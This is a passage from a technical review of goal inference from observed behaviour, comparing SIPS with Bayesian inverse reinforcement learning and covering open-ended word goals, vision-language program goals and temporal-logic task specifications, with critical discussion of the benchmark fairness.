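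To see the effect in the maze with the two doors, suppose there are 10 particles for each gem. In all the yellow particles, the agent plans to walk to the first door. In seven of the blue ones, it plans to fetch the second key first, and in the other three it overlooks the second door and heads for the first. The agent's first step towards the first door reduces the weights of those seven to almost zero, so the probability of yellow rises to 10/13, or 77%. The other five steps don't change this, because all 13 remaining plans include them. The Boltzmann model had reached 92% by the same point.

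At the door, the next step in the yellow plans is to unlock it. The three blue plans have ended, so SIPS runs the planner again. Suppose two of the new blue plans turn back for the second key and the third unlocks the door. The agent then takes one step back. Every particle that predicted unlocking has the agent on the wrong square and has two facts wrong, about the key and the lock, so its weight falls by a factor of about a million. Almost all the remaining weight is on the two blue particles that turned back. The observer's belief in blue rises from 23% to nearly 100% in one step.

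SIPS can recognise a failed plan for the same reason. A particle's weight depends on whether its plan predicted the agent's behaviour, regardless of whether the goal is still within reach. If the agent uses its only key on the first door, a particle with the blue gem as its goal keeps its weight if it predicted this. In the maze where the agent wasted its key, SIPS already favoured the blue gem when the agent turned towards the first door, and still favoured it after the agent used the key.

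With so few particles, the right explanation can be missing. In the example, each blue particle overlooks the second door with probability 0.3, so there is about a 3% chance that none of the 10 does. All the blue particles would then lose their weight at the first step. SIPS has two ways to repair its collection when a few particles hold most of the weight:

- **Resampling** makes copies of heavy particles and drops light ones. SIPS resamples when the effective number of particles, a measure of how evenly they share the weight, falls below a quarter of the total.
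- **Rejuvenation** then tries to revise the particles. Sometimes it proposes a different goal, preferably one close to the agent's current position, and simulates a new agent from the start. Otherwise it finds roughly where a particle's plan departed from the observed path and plans again from there. It accepts or rejects each change by a rule like the one in PolicyWalk, so the particles still approximate the posterior.

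Rejuvenation can bring back a goal that SIPS had dropped, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found it necessary when the agent's plans were very inefficient or failed. But it takes extra computing time and is hard to tune, so they left it out of their main accuracy tests. In those tests, SIPS usually did better than a Bayesian IRL baseline that had no advance knowledge of the agent's path.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result that an observer can't separate an agent's goals from its limitations using behaviour alone also applies to SIPS. The observer has to assume the search algorithm, the heuristic and the distribution of budgets. These assumptions are more specific than Boltzmann rationality, so they are more informative if correct but could mislead the observer more if wrong. Both SIPS and Boltzmann rationality would poorly describe an agent that plans perfectly but often forgets where the keys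 are.

### Goals that aren't on a list

All the methods so far need a list of candidate goals. If the true goal isn't on it, the observer can only choose the least bad alternative. A very long list isn't a good solution, because the observer then has to simulate agents with hundreds of different goals.

In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) used the agent's progress to generate candidate goals. They studied a game called Block Words, in which someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and an observer guesses the word. Earlier versions limited the answer to a list of 5 to 20 words. Theirs allowed any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which gave 145 to 807 candidates, depending on the blocks.

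The open-ended SIPS algorithm completes the partial words on the table using a model of which letters tend to follow each other in English. If the agent has put I on top of N and K, the algorithm may propose "pink". It then simulates an agent with this goal and checks whether the observed actions make sense. If the agent next puts T on top of P, "pink" loses most of its weight, because an agent spelling it would have to take the T off again to reach the P.

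Each new candidate g starts with the weight

w = P(g, simulated plans, observed states and actions) / Q(g),

where Q(g) is the probability that the algorithm would propose that word. The division keeps easily suggested words from getting an unfair advantage. If the algorithm is ten times as likely to propose "pink" as "sink", each proposal of "pink" counts for a tenth as much.

The simulated agent also differs from the one in the original SIPS. It still has a limited search budget, but it chooses each action by a softmax over the estimated costs of reaching the goal. This version therefore combines limited planning with the random errors of Boltzmann rationality, so the softmax no longer distinguishes SIPS from Bayesian IRL.

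To test the algorithm as a model of human reasoning, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues asked 100 people to guess the words in 16 such scenarios. They scored the overlap between two sets of guesses from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Open-ended SIPS with only two particles had an overlap of 0.35 with people's guesses. Exact Bayesian inference over every possible word scored 0.31, and completing partial words without checking them against a planner scored between 0.30 and 0.32. Two groups of people had an overlap of 0.44 with each other.

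The advantage is modest, but the pattern of errors supports the explanation. In some scenarios, the first few letters suggested the wrong word. People and the two-particle algorithm tended to stick with that word, while exact inference stayed uncertain. In other scenarios, a plausible completion made no sense given the agent's latest move. People and open-ended SIPS were considerably more accurate there than the method that only completed words, so people seem to consider whether an action makes sense for a given goal.

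The SIPS model matched people slightly better when its simulated agent used a simple breadth-first search than when it used A\*, which counts against the model's more detailed assumptions. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues suggest that people may not simulate the details of someone else's search when there are many possible goals.

### Goals written as programs

Completing words works because spelling has familiar patterns. For household tasks, *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) gets its candidates from a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The aim is for a robot to see a task one to three times and then do it with other objects in another room.

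The model proposes short Python programs that describe what the demonstrator may have intended, such as putting the utensils in the pot upright, in order of size. Given a new scene, each program finds the relevant objects and produces a specification for a planner. The specification can order subgoals and set conditions that must hold throughout, so it is a simple temporal formula that can describe more than the final state.

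The planner then scores each program by how sensible the demonstration would have been if the program were right. Zandonati and colleagues split this probability into two stages, each with its own rationality parameter:

P(movement | program) = Σ P(movement | strategy, program) × P(strategy | program),

summing over strategies. A strategy is a list of steps, like "pick up the mug, then put it on the coaster". The demonstrator is more likely to choose a strategy that has many cheap ways to succeed, and more likely to carry it out with an efficient movement.

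To assess the observed strategy, the planner also generates alternatives that the demonstrator could have used. Carrying an object by way of the sink suggests that visiting the sink was a subgoal only if there was a more direct route.

The score must also favour specific explanations. Both "put the mug on the coaster" and "put the mug on the coaster and keep it upright" fit a demonstration in which the mug stays upright. If only 2% of the efficient ways to move the mug keep it upright, an upright movement is 50 times as probable under the second explanation. The planner estimates such percentages by sampling many movements. The vision-language model receives the scores and revises its programs, and the process repeats.

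The first test used 35 tasks in which an agent slides coloured shapes around a table. Zandonati and colleagues compared their method with the same vision-language model without the planner's scores. The figures are the percentages of new layouts in which the inferred program led to the right result:

| Tasks | With the planner's scores | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial, one demonstration | 30 | 19 |
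| Spatial, three demonstrations | 59 | 22 |
| With conditions or counting, three demonstrations | 24 | 14 |

Extra demonstrations helped very little without the planner's scores. When the method used those scores, it identified the intended task more often after three demonstrations than people did after one.

On a real robot arm with four long tidying tasks, the method recovered the demonstrator's intent 75% of the time, and the version without scores never did. The inferred programs led to successful plans in 42% of new scenes after one demonstration and 57% after three, compared with 10% after three demonstrations without scores. That last gap overstates the benefit of scoring, because the unscored version did better when its prompt left out the description of the scene. Zandonati and colleagues report a 28-point margin over their baselines for three demonstrations.

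With only four tasks, 75% means the method succeeded on three and failed on one. The success rates are also for plans in computer reconstructions of the scenes, and the physical robot sometimes missed or dropped objects too. The study shows that checking proposed goals against a planner is useful, but it didn't include Bayesian IRL, so it doesn't show an advantage over the standard method. The planner can only pick up, move and place objects, which limits the goals the robot can infer. For example, no program in this system could describe wiping the table.

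## How did Bayesian IRL do against a symbolic planner, and was the test fair?

The 2020 study by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is the most direct test of Bayesian IRL against a method that plans with logical facts. They compared it with SIPS, their algorithm that infers goals by simulating agents with limited search budgets, and concluded that SIPS "outperforms Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning baselines". Their results support this for speed in large problems, but less so for accuracy. One version of Bayesian IRL, which got help with its planning, ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS in all four domains once the agent was three quarters of the way through.

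### Why compare SIPS with Bayesian IRL?

SIPS and Bayesian IRL can start from the same candidate goals and the same prior, and both return a probability for each goal, so any difference in their answers must come from how they model the agent or how they plan. Bayesian IRL was also the obvious baseline because its Boltzmann likelihood was already standard in research on how people infer goals. SIPS was meant to fix two weaknesses of Bayesian IRL, which treats every mistake as a slip in choosing an action and has to solve a whole planning problem for each goal before the first observation.

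SIPS attributes the agent's mistakes to limited search instead of slips, and it also replaces Bayesian IRL's value iteration with a search that starts from the agent's current state. If SIPS does better, we can't tell from the comparison alone which change was responsible.

### The baseline

For each candidate goal, the baseline gives a reward of 1 in states where the goal holds and 0 elsewhere. Value iteration with γ = 0.9 estimates the Q-values, and the softmax turns them into action probabilities. The prior is uniform, and because the list of goals is finite, the baseline can apply Bayes' rule exactly and doesn't need a sampler like PolicyWalk.

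Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set β to 1 in the accuracy tests because this value did well in preliminary trials. In the maze case studies they set it to 5, which brought the results closer to the range of human judgements.

Ordinary value iteration updates every state on each pass, which is impossible in the larger domains. Both versions of the baseline therefore update one state at a time. The random version picks states uniformly and makes 250,000 updates, or 10,000 in the smallest domain. The oracle version picks only states that appear in the test runs, which it receives in advance, and makes 10,000 updates, or 2,500 in the smallest domain. An observer watching an agent in real time couldn't use the oracle version, but it shows roughly how Bayesian IRL might do if planning were less of an obstacle.

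### Accuracy in four domains

The domains differ enormously in size:

- In Taxi, a taxi takes a passenger to a destination. There are three candidate goals and 125 states.
- Doors, Keys & Gems is the maze with three gems and about 100,000 states.
- In Block Words, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. It also has about 100,000 states.
- In Intrusion Detection, an attacker carries out one of 20 sets of attacks, such as data theft, on up to 10 servers. It has about 10^30 states.

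Some of the test runs followed optimal plans, and the rest came from the simulated agent that SIPS assumes. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method ranked the true goal first when the agent was a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through:

| Domain | SIPS | Bayesian IRL, random | Bayesian IRL, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 53, 56, 67 | 33, 42, 92 | 42, 44, 86 |
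| Doors, Keys & Gems | 74, 74, 74 | 33, 33, 33 | 44, 60, 80 |
| Block Words | 78, 84, 91 | 42, 49, 56 | 73, 80, 96 |
| Intrusion Detection | 65, 87, 87 | 5, 5, 5 | 94, 100, 100 |

The random version did no better than guessing in the maze and in Intrusion Detection. SIPS led the oracle version for the first half of the run in every domain except Intrusion Detection. That lead matters for a helper that has to act early. Three quarters of the way through, the oracle version was ahead of SIPS in every domain, and the random version was also ahead of SIPS in Taxi.

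Some of these differences are small. The reported percentages match totals of 36, 35, 45 and 60 runs in the four domains. If those totals are right, the oracle version beat SIPS at the three-quarter mark by two runs in the maze, two in Block Words, seven in Taxi and eight in Intrusion Detection. Overall, it would have been right in 162 of 176 runs and SIPS in 143.

Three quarters of the way through the non-optimal runs, the oracle version of Bayesian IRL was also ahead of SIPS in Taxi (79% to 67%), the maze (75% to 70%) and Intrusion Detection (100% to 80%). SIPS led only in Block Words (97% to 93%), even though its own agent model produced these runs, which might have given it an advantage.

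### Confidence in the right goal

SIPS usually gave the true goal a higher probability than Bayesian IRL did. Halfway through Block Words, SIPS gave the right word an average probability of 83%, compared with 29% for the oracle version of Bayesian IRL. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent model, because a few actions can be strong evidence for a particular plan if the randomness is in the planning and not in each action.

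However, the choice of β also limits the baseline's confidence. No Q-value exceeds 1 if the agent collects the reward once, so with β = 1 no action can be more than about 2.7 times as probable as another in the same state. Ten steps from the goal, a step in the right direction is only 1.08 times as probable as a step in the wrong one. The oracle version ranked the true goal first in every Intrusion Detection run by the halfway point, but gave it an average probability of only 24%. A higher β would have made it more confident with the same Q-values.

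The average probability assigned to the true goal is also a poor measure of accuracy, because it rewards overconfidence. Suppose the evidence makes one goal 60% likely and the other 40%. An observer who reports those probabilities will score 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while one who claims to be certain of the more likely goal will average 0.6.

SIPS seems to have been overconfident in Intrusion Detection. Three quarters of the way through the non-optimal runs, it gave the true goal an average probability of 80%, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points. Its ranking score had the same average and spread. That is what we would see if SIPS was nearly certain of the right goal in 32 runs and nearly certain of a wrong one in the other eight. The accuracy tests left out rejuvenation, the step that can bring back a dropped goal, so SIPS had little chance to recover after dropping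 the right one.

### Speed

The clearest advantage of SIPS is that it can begin without solving the whole problem. The table gives the start-up time in seconds, followed by the average time per observed step with start-up included:

| Domain | SIPS | Bayesian IRL, random | Bayesian IRL, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 13; 2.6 | 2.2; 0.16 | 1.6; 0.12 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3.3; 0.86 | 3,326; 154 | 150; 7.0 |
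| Block Words | 21; 4.2 | 687; 64 | 22; 2.1 |
| Intrusion Detection | 375; 28 | 18,038; 1,069 | 98; 6.0 |

In the maze, SIPS was ready in 3.3 seconds, while the random version of Bayesian IRL took 55 minutes. In the other three domains, the oracle version took less time per step than SIPS. The random version did too in Taxi, which has only 125 states. But it was far slower than SIPS in Block Words and Intrusion Detection, so the oracle version's speed there depended on knowing in advance which states would matter.

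SIPS was written in Julia and ran on a 1.9 GHz Intel i7, while the baselines were written in Python, which is usually slower, and ran on a 2.9 GHz i9. Because these differences affect running time, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also counted the states each method visited. In the maze, SIPS visited about 2,100, the random version 250,000 and the oracle version 10,000. The random version visited about 120 times as many states as SIPS and took about 180 times as long per step, so the differences in language and machine can't explain most of SIPS's speed advantage.

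The timings are also for an observer who watches each maze only once. Value iteration takes a long time at first, but the observer can reuse its Q-values for every later agent in the same maze. SIPS takes about 18 seconds to process a typical run of about 20 steps, while inference from a finished table of Q-values would take two or three seconds. If the random version had worked, it would have taken less total time than SIPS after roughly 220 runs in the same maze. That might be useful in a warehouse with a fixed layout, but not for a robot entering a new home.

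### Why value iteration failed

The random version did poorly because it ran too few updates, so its accuracy is almost no evidence for or against Boltzmann rationality. In a corridor leading to a gem, the gem's value spreads backwards one state at a time, and only when the algorithm happens to update the next state in line. With 100,000 states, each random update has one chance in 100,000 of being the right one, so 250,000 updates move the value 2.5 steps on average, and a million move it 10. Side routes help a little, but at the start of a 20-step run the Q-values will usually still be zero for every goal. The softmax then makes every action equally likely, and the posterior stays at one third for each gem. In Taxi, 10,000 updates over 125 states are enough to move the value 80 steps.

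Zhi-Xuan and colleagues contradict themselves about whether the baseline converged in Block Words. They describe 250,000 updates as "sufficient for convergence in the Block Words domain", but later write that value iteration failed to converge everywhere except Taxi. The second statement fits the numbers better. Three quarters of the way through each trajectory, the random version gave the right word an average probability of 21%, barely above the initial 20%, although it ranked that word first in 56% of runs. Its Q-values evidently carried some information, but far less than the oracle version's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also report that a million updates didn't improve results appreciably, which may be what they meant by "sufficient", but a slow method can stop making noticeable progress long before it converges.

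The oracle version isn't a clean test of Boltzmann rationality either. It never updates states outside the recorded runs, so those states presumably keep a starting value of zero. Suppose two equally short routes lead to the red gem, ten steps away, and the recorded run takes the left one. An exact calculation would give each first step a probability of 50%. If the right-hand route has a value of zero, the oracle version gives the left step 60% (with β = 1) and wrongly treats that step as evidence for the red gem.

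The Taxi results suggest that this made a difference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that both versions converged there. If both had reached the exact Q-values, they would have had the same posterior, but three quarters of the way through, one ranked the true goal first 92% of the time and the other 86%. The oracle's accuracy therefore isn't a reliable estimate of what exact Bayesian IRL would achieve in the larger domains.

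Taxi is therefore the only domain in which ordinary Bayesian IRL ran as intended. Bayesian IRL was less accurate than SIPS early in the run there, but much more accurate late in the run. But Taxi is the smallest domain, and an agent there has few chances to make the kind of irreversible planning mistake that SIPS was designed to recognise.

### Testing SIPS on other agents

The agent that produced the non-optimal runs had the same search noise and the same distribution of budgets as the agent SIPS assumed. This gave SIPS an advantage that it wouldn't have with a real person, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested it on other agents in the maze and in Block Words. The figures are the percentages of runs in which SIPS ranked the true goal first at three quarters:

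| Source of the behaviour | Maze | Block Words |
|---|---|---|
| SIPS's own agent model | 73 | 87 |
| The same model, with an average budget of 8 states instead of 38 | 53 | 70 |
| Boltzmann agents with β = 50 | 58 | 82 |
| Optimal agents | 80 | 80 |
| Five people | 79 | 73 |

SIPS still performed fairly well, especially with the human plans. Part of the drop in performance for agents with small budgets is unavoidable, because their behaviour is more random and reveals less about their goals.

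The heuristic matters more. In one Block Words test, the simulated agent used a heuristic that estimated the distance to its goal reasonably well. SIPS ranked the right word first in 77% of runs when it assumed the same heuristic, and in 33% when it assumed a crude one that only counts the missing parts of the goal. Random guessing among the five words would score 20%. An observer that assumes the wrong heuristic can therefore do badly even with the right general theory of limited planning.

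These tests covered only SIPS. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues didn't report how Bayesian IRL did on the Boltzmann agents, whose mistakes fit its assumptions, or on the human plans. The human plans would have been the fairest data for comparing the two methods, because neither method had generated them.

### A more accurate rival

The supplement to the SIPS paper adds another benchmark, plan recognition as planning, which scores each goal by how much longer the observed route is than the best route to that goal. Three quarters of the way through the observed route, this method ranked the true goal first in 83% of the non-optimal maze runs and in every other run. SIPS scored 70% on the non-optimal maze runs.

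Plan recognition was much slower than SIPS because it finds a new optimal plan for every goal at every step. Each step took nearly four times as long in the maze and about 12 times as long in Intrusion Detection. Both methods ran on the same machine with the same search software, so this speed comparison is fairer than the one with Bayesian IRL.

But some of these successes must be ties. Halfway through the optimal Taxi runs, plan recognition ranked the true goal first 100% of the time but gave it an average probability of 36%. With β = 1, the value used for this method in the maze examples, a goal that beat both others by even one step would get at least 58%. Ties may also have helped SIPS. A quarter of the way through the non-optimal maze runs, it ranked the true goal first 75% of the time but gave it an average probability of 35%.

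Zhi-Xuan and colleagues caution that accuracy scores can hide how a method's beliefs change over time, and that most of their domains don't allow irreversible failures. These points are a reasonable defence of SIPS, since plan recognition rules out the true goal as soon as the agent makes it unreachable. But they also mean the accuracy figures barely test the main reason for preferring SIPS.

### Agreement with people

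The best evidence for SIPS's agent model is a small study of human judgements. Eight people watched ten runs in the maze, six of which included notable mistakes, and after every sixth step they rated how likely each gem was to be the agent's goal. SIPS's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the average human ratings, compared with 0.51 for the oracle version of Bayesian IRL. For the run in which the agent turns back for a second key, the correlations were 0.99 for SIPS and 0.80 for Bayesian IRL.

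The gap is large and is consistent with the cases in which Bayesian IRL was slow to notice that an agent had turned back or ruined its plan. But this was a pilot study of one domain, with runs chosen to show these mistakes, and the supplement gives the number of people as five instead of eight. SIPS also had more freedom to fit the cases, because it measured distance along the maze's corridors in one of the four published examples and ignored the walls in the other three. Part of the baseline's disagreement with people comes from discounting, which made it favour nearer gems, rather than from its assumption about mistakes.

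The survey *Modeling Human Behavior Part I* (2022) describes the result as a "strong match" between SIPS and human performance. That describes the correlation fairly, but it was based on so few people that it needed a larger follow-up.

### Later tests

The closest thing to a replication is *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, which three of the original five authors helped write. It analysed judgements from 18 people in the maze and 27 in Block Words, with 16 runs in each domain. Its Boltzmann baseline was fairer than the original because each action had a penalty of 1, with no discounting to favour nearby goals, and the researchers chose β to best fit the human judgements.

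The model with limited planning, extended to include slips and confused goals, correlated with people's judgements at 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 in Block Words. Overall, it fitted those judgements better than the Boltzmann model did in both domains. In one run, an agent trying to spell "pear" stacked "paer". People recognised the intended word as soon as all four letters were in place, while the Boltzmann model favoured "reap", which was fewer moves away.

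The extended model also had more chances to fit the data, because the researchers tried 24 combinations of its parameters in the maze and 48 in Block Words, but only six values of β for the Boltzmann model. To check for overfitting, they ranked each model's settings from best to worst and compared settings of the same rank. In Block Words, the extended model did better in all but one of these comparisons, so the extra choices probably don't explain its whole advantage.

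A separate group found support for the idea that people expect others to plan as they go. In *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024) analysed judgements from 95 of the 100 people they recruited, using Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes to marked squares. When the player moved towards a goal it couldn't reach, people's average confidence in the reachable goal fell from 56% to 24%, so they evidently didn't rule out a goal just because it was impossible.

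A model that simulated a player with limited lookahead fitted these judgements much better than plan recognition with complete plans. But in two of the three types of puzzle, Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose moves that were equally good for both goals, so under plan recognition the moves gave no evidence about which goal the player had. They didn't test Bayesian IRL with exact Q-values.

Another study shows how much the source of the data can matter. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) inferred how far ahead agents search. In mazes, their method predicted 44% of the agents' next actions and a Boltzmann model predicted 20%. As in the SIPS study, the new method's own model generated the agents, and Jacob and colleagues describe this test as a check under ideal conditions. On records of people playing chess and describing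 colours to each other, their method matched or beat the Boltzmann model. These human data are better evidence for modelling limited search, although they were used to test a different algorithm from SIPS.

SIPS has also done badly as a baseline. *Improved Inference of Human Intent by Combining Plan Recognition and Language Feedback* (Idrees, Yun and colleagues, 2023) compared it with a robot that tracks several tasks at once and can ask the user questions. SIPS found no workable plans in the kitchen domain. In the blocks domain, the new method was about 30% more accurate, and SIPS needed 41 to 43 seconds per step, while an older method based on task hierarchies needed 1 to 9. But Idrees and colleagues used SIPS's default settings, which assume that the agent has one fixed goal, in tests where people often switched between goals. This made the test unfair to SIPS, just as the random version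 was an unfair test of Boltzmann rationality.

No independent group seems to have repeated the original comparison, but researchers still use SIPS as a component of larger models. For example, *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) uses SIPS to infer what other agents want and believe, so that an observer can decide whether to learn by watching them or by exploring.

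### A better baseline

A new comparison wouldn't need value iteration, because the observer only needs Q-values for the actions available in each state the agent visits. A planner can find these by searching from each of those states. Ying and colleagues do this with A\*, the search algorithm that SIPS's simulated agent is based on. Chandra and colleagues run A\* backwards from the goal so they can reuse most of the search when the agent moves.

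Zhi-Xuan, who led the work on SIPS, has since adopted a Boltzmann model too. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant for a two-player version of the maze with four gems. The assistant estimates Q-values near the current state, improves them as the agent moves, and can put a prior on β instead of fixing it. There are few enough goals for it to consider every one, so it doesn't need a particle filter. The approach that was too slow in 2020 is therefore practical in a closely related maze when the planner doesn't have to solve the whole state space.

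Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used a similar planner in the open-ended version of Block Words and showed that its computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals, the search budget and the number of steps. With three gems, a budget of 100 search iterations and a run of 20 steps, it needs at most 6,000 iterations. The random version of the old baseline made 250,000 updates in the maze and still failed to distinguish between the gems.

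These two planners stop when their budget runs out, so they combine Boltzmann rationality with limited planning. A pure Bayesian IRL baseline would let the search finish, use a fixed cost per step instead of discounting, and assign a large but finite cost to goals the agent can no longer reach. The observer could then limit only the search budget, so any difference between the two results would come from the assumption about how far ahead the agent plans. The 2020 comparison couldn't separate the effect of that assumption from the effect of how much computation value iteration needs.

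## What if the goal is a rule about the whole course of events?

Most of the goals so far have been states to reach, such as holding the blue gem. Other goals concern the order of events. Suppose an agent's rule is "fetch the key before opening the door, and never enter the wet room". The agent starts in a hall, and the key, the door and the wet room are each one step away in different directions. The door is unlocked, so the agent could break the rule by opening it without the key. A trip ends when the agent opens the door.

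### What a reward on the current state can't express

If the state records only where the agent is, no reward function describes this goal. An obedient agent turns towards the key the first time it is in the hall and towards the door the second time. But when rewards depend only on location, the best move from the hall is the same on every visit. If that move is towards the key, the agent should keep going back to the key and never open the door, and if it is towards the door, the agent should never fetch the key. Obedient behaviour can be optimal only if the two moves are equally good, and then opening the door first is also optimal.

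Bayesian IRL would settle on such a tie. It assumes a stationary policy, so if a step towards the key has probability p, a step towards the door has probability at most 1 − p. The joint probability of the two choices in the hall is therefore at most 1/4, whatever the rewards and β are. After watching many obedient trips, the observer would be confident that the agent doesn't care whether it gets the key or opens the door first, and would expect it to open the door first about half the time.

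The wet room causes a different problem. If entering it has a negative reward, a large enough reward elsewhere can outweigh that penalty, and a second visit is penalised as much as the first. Under the rule, no reward justifies entering, and once the agent has entered, a second visit makes no further difference.

Both problems disappear if the state also records whether the agent has fetched the key and whether it has broken the rule. In this version, opening the door with the key earns a reward of 1, and an agent that has broken the rule earns nothing. With γ = 0.9 and β = 5, the Boltzmann model gives the step towards the key a probability of 0.97 on the first visit to the hall, and gives the step towards the door a probability of 0.72 on the second. The product of these probabilities is 0.69, at least 2.8 times the product under any reward that depends only on location. Over ten trips that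 obey the rule, the ratio grows to about 27,000.

So the limit lies in how the observer describes the state, and Bayes' rule still works. The states in the gem mazes already included some memory of past events, because they recorded keys and open doors. The difficulty is knowing which facts to record. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* extends the standard method to non-Markovian rewards, which depend on history. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2022) cites a proof by Abel and colleagues that no reward based only on the current state can capture certain kinds of task.

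### The rule as a formula and as an automaton

Temporal logic offers a compact way to write such rules. The most common version is linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. It adds four operators to "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬):

- **X p** ("next"): p holds at the next step.
- **F p** ("eventually"): p holds now or at some later step.
- **G p** ("always"): p holds now and at every later step.
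- **p U q** ("until"): q holds at some point, and p holds at every step before that.

The agent's rule, including the requirement that it does open the door, becomes

(¬door U key) ∧ F door ∧ G ¬wet.

The English sentence leaves open whether the agent must ever fetch the key, so we have to decide this when we write the formula. "Until" requires the agent to fetch the key eventually, so an agent that stays in the hall forever violates the first part of the formula. To forbid only opening the door without the key, we would write (¬door U key) ∨ G ¬door and drop F door.

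A program can turn the formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a few states that remembers only as much of the past as the formula needs:

| Automaton state | After fetching the key | After opening the door | After entering the wet room |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key yet | Key fetched | Broken | Broken |
| Key fetched | Key fetched | Satisfied | Broken |
| Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied | Broken |
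| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

If the observer tracks the automaton's state along with the agent's location, the problem is an ordinary decision process again, because the automaton's state records the part of the history that matters to the goal.

### Bayesian inference over formulas

*Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) computes a posterior over formulas instead of reward functions. (This is a different group from the Shah and colleagues who trained a neural network to act as a planner.) Every formula follows a template with three kinds of clause: conditions that must always hold, subtasks that the agent must eventually complete, and pairs of subtasks that it must complete in a given order. The key-and-door rule has four clauses: never enter the wet room, fetch the key, open the door, and fetch the key before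 opening the door. The observer knows the list of possible clauses and has to infer which ones belong to the task.

The prior includes each possible "always" or "eventually" clause with probability 0.8. Shah and colleagues offer three priors for the order of subtasks. One puts all the subtasks in a single sequence. Another splits them into separate sequences that can be interleaved, and the third arranges them in trees, where a subtask must come before everything below it.

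The likelihood favours restrictive formulas. A formula with N clauses allows 2^N combinations of true and false clauses, and only one of these makes the whole formula true. Shah and colleagues treat the combinations as equally likely by chance, so if a demonstration satisfies two formulas with N₁ and N₂ clauses,

P(demonstration | formula 1) / P(demonstration | formula 2) = 2^(N₁ − N₂).

Each trip that obeys the full four-clause rule therefore favours it over "never enter the wet room" alone by 8 to 1, and five such trips favour it by 32,768 to 1. A trip that breaks a rule gets a small fixed probability under that rule, chosen so that one violation cancels the evidence from four trips that obey it.

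In the first test, a simulated agent visited four places in a fixed order and avoided five randomly placed threats. In the second, it visited five places, three of them in a fixed order. Shah and colleagues measured the similarity between the true and inferred formulas by dividing the number of clauses in both by the number in either. If the true formula has four clauses and the inferred one adds a fifth, the score is 80%. They report over 90% similarity both in these tests and on recordings of people setting a dinner table. In the second test, the true formula was among the five most probable after ten demonstrations. A likelihood that ignored the number of clauses did worse, because it favoured simple formulas that captured little of the task.

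The inference took about 10 minutes with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50. The baseline, TempLogIn, searches for formulas systematically and also needs examples of unacceptable behaviour. It missed the temporal structure when limited to three clauses, and when the limit was five it hadn't finished after 24 hours. TempLogIn isn't an IRL method, so this result isn't evidence about Bayesian IRL.

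Unlike Bayesian IRL, the likelihood doesn't account for the layout of the environment. If the key lies on the only path to the door, every agent will reach the key first, whether or not it cares about the order. Five such trips would still count as 32 to 1 evidence for the ordering clause. Bayesian IRL would give the order no weight, because planning would show that it was unavoidable.

### Comparing a formula with chance

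Jha and Rushby (2022), in *Inferring and Conveying Intentionality*, use a likelihood that takes the environment into account. Let p be the fraction of n demonstrations that satisfy a formula, and q the fraction of random action sequences that do. With a uniform prior, the posterior is approximately

P(formula | demonstrations) ∝ exp(n × D(p ‖ q)) if p ≥ q, and 0 otherwise,

where D(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If all the demonstrations satisfy the formula, each one multiplies its weight by 1/q. When random behaviour puts the key first half the time, five trips favour the ordering rule by 32 to 1, as before. When it does so 99% of the time, they favour it by only 1.05 to 1.

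Their example is a grid with lava, water, drying tiles and charging stations. The agent must reach a charger without touching lava, and if it gets wet, it must dry off before charging. The algorithm found the right formula in about 95 seconds after checking 172 candidates, about 18% of those it could have considered. It found this formula even though some demonstrations also fitted a wrong rule, that the agent should get wet and then dry off before charging.

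Jha and Rushby give two reasons for preferring formulas to numerical rewards. Numbers lack logical structure, so an observer can't easily reason about what they imply, and rewards learned for separate tasks don't combine well. For example, if we add a reward for reaching the key to a reward for reaching the door, an agent may collect the larger reward repeatedly, whereas joining two formulas with "and" requires both. But Jha and Rushby also describe a formula as a reward of 1 for a whole path that satisfies it and 0 for any other path. Traditional IRL can capture the charging rule once the state includes whether the robot is wet and whether it has charged while wet.

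This method also handles bad planners poorly because, unlike SIPS, it treats a failed plan as evidence that the agent had a different goal. Suppose an agent wants the blue gem but wastes its only key on every trip. None of its trips satisfies "eventually get the blue gem", and all of them satisfy "never get the blue gem". If random behaviour ever succeeds, p is smaller than q and the true goal gets a probability of zero.

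### Constraints without templates

Later methods allow formulas of any shape. Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, assume that the observer knows the reward for the task and has to infer the rule that the demonstrators obeyed while pursuing it. Their method alternates between two steps:

1. A genetic algorithm recombines and mutates formulas. It looks for one that every demonstration satisfies and that the learner's earlier policies often violate, with a penalty for long formulas.
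2. Reinforcement learning finds a policy that earns as much reward as possible while obeying the new formula. To make this possible, the learner adds the automaton's state to the environment's.

If the new policy takes a shortcut that no demonstrator took, the next formula can forbid it. Cho and colleagues tested the method on two navigation tasks, a surface-wiping task, and a task that involved inserting a peg into a shallow hole. One navigation rule resembles the key-and-door rule. The agent must always avoid red regions, and it must avoid blue regions until it reaches a green one.

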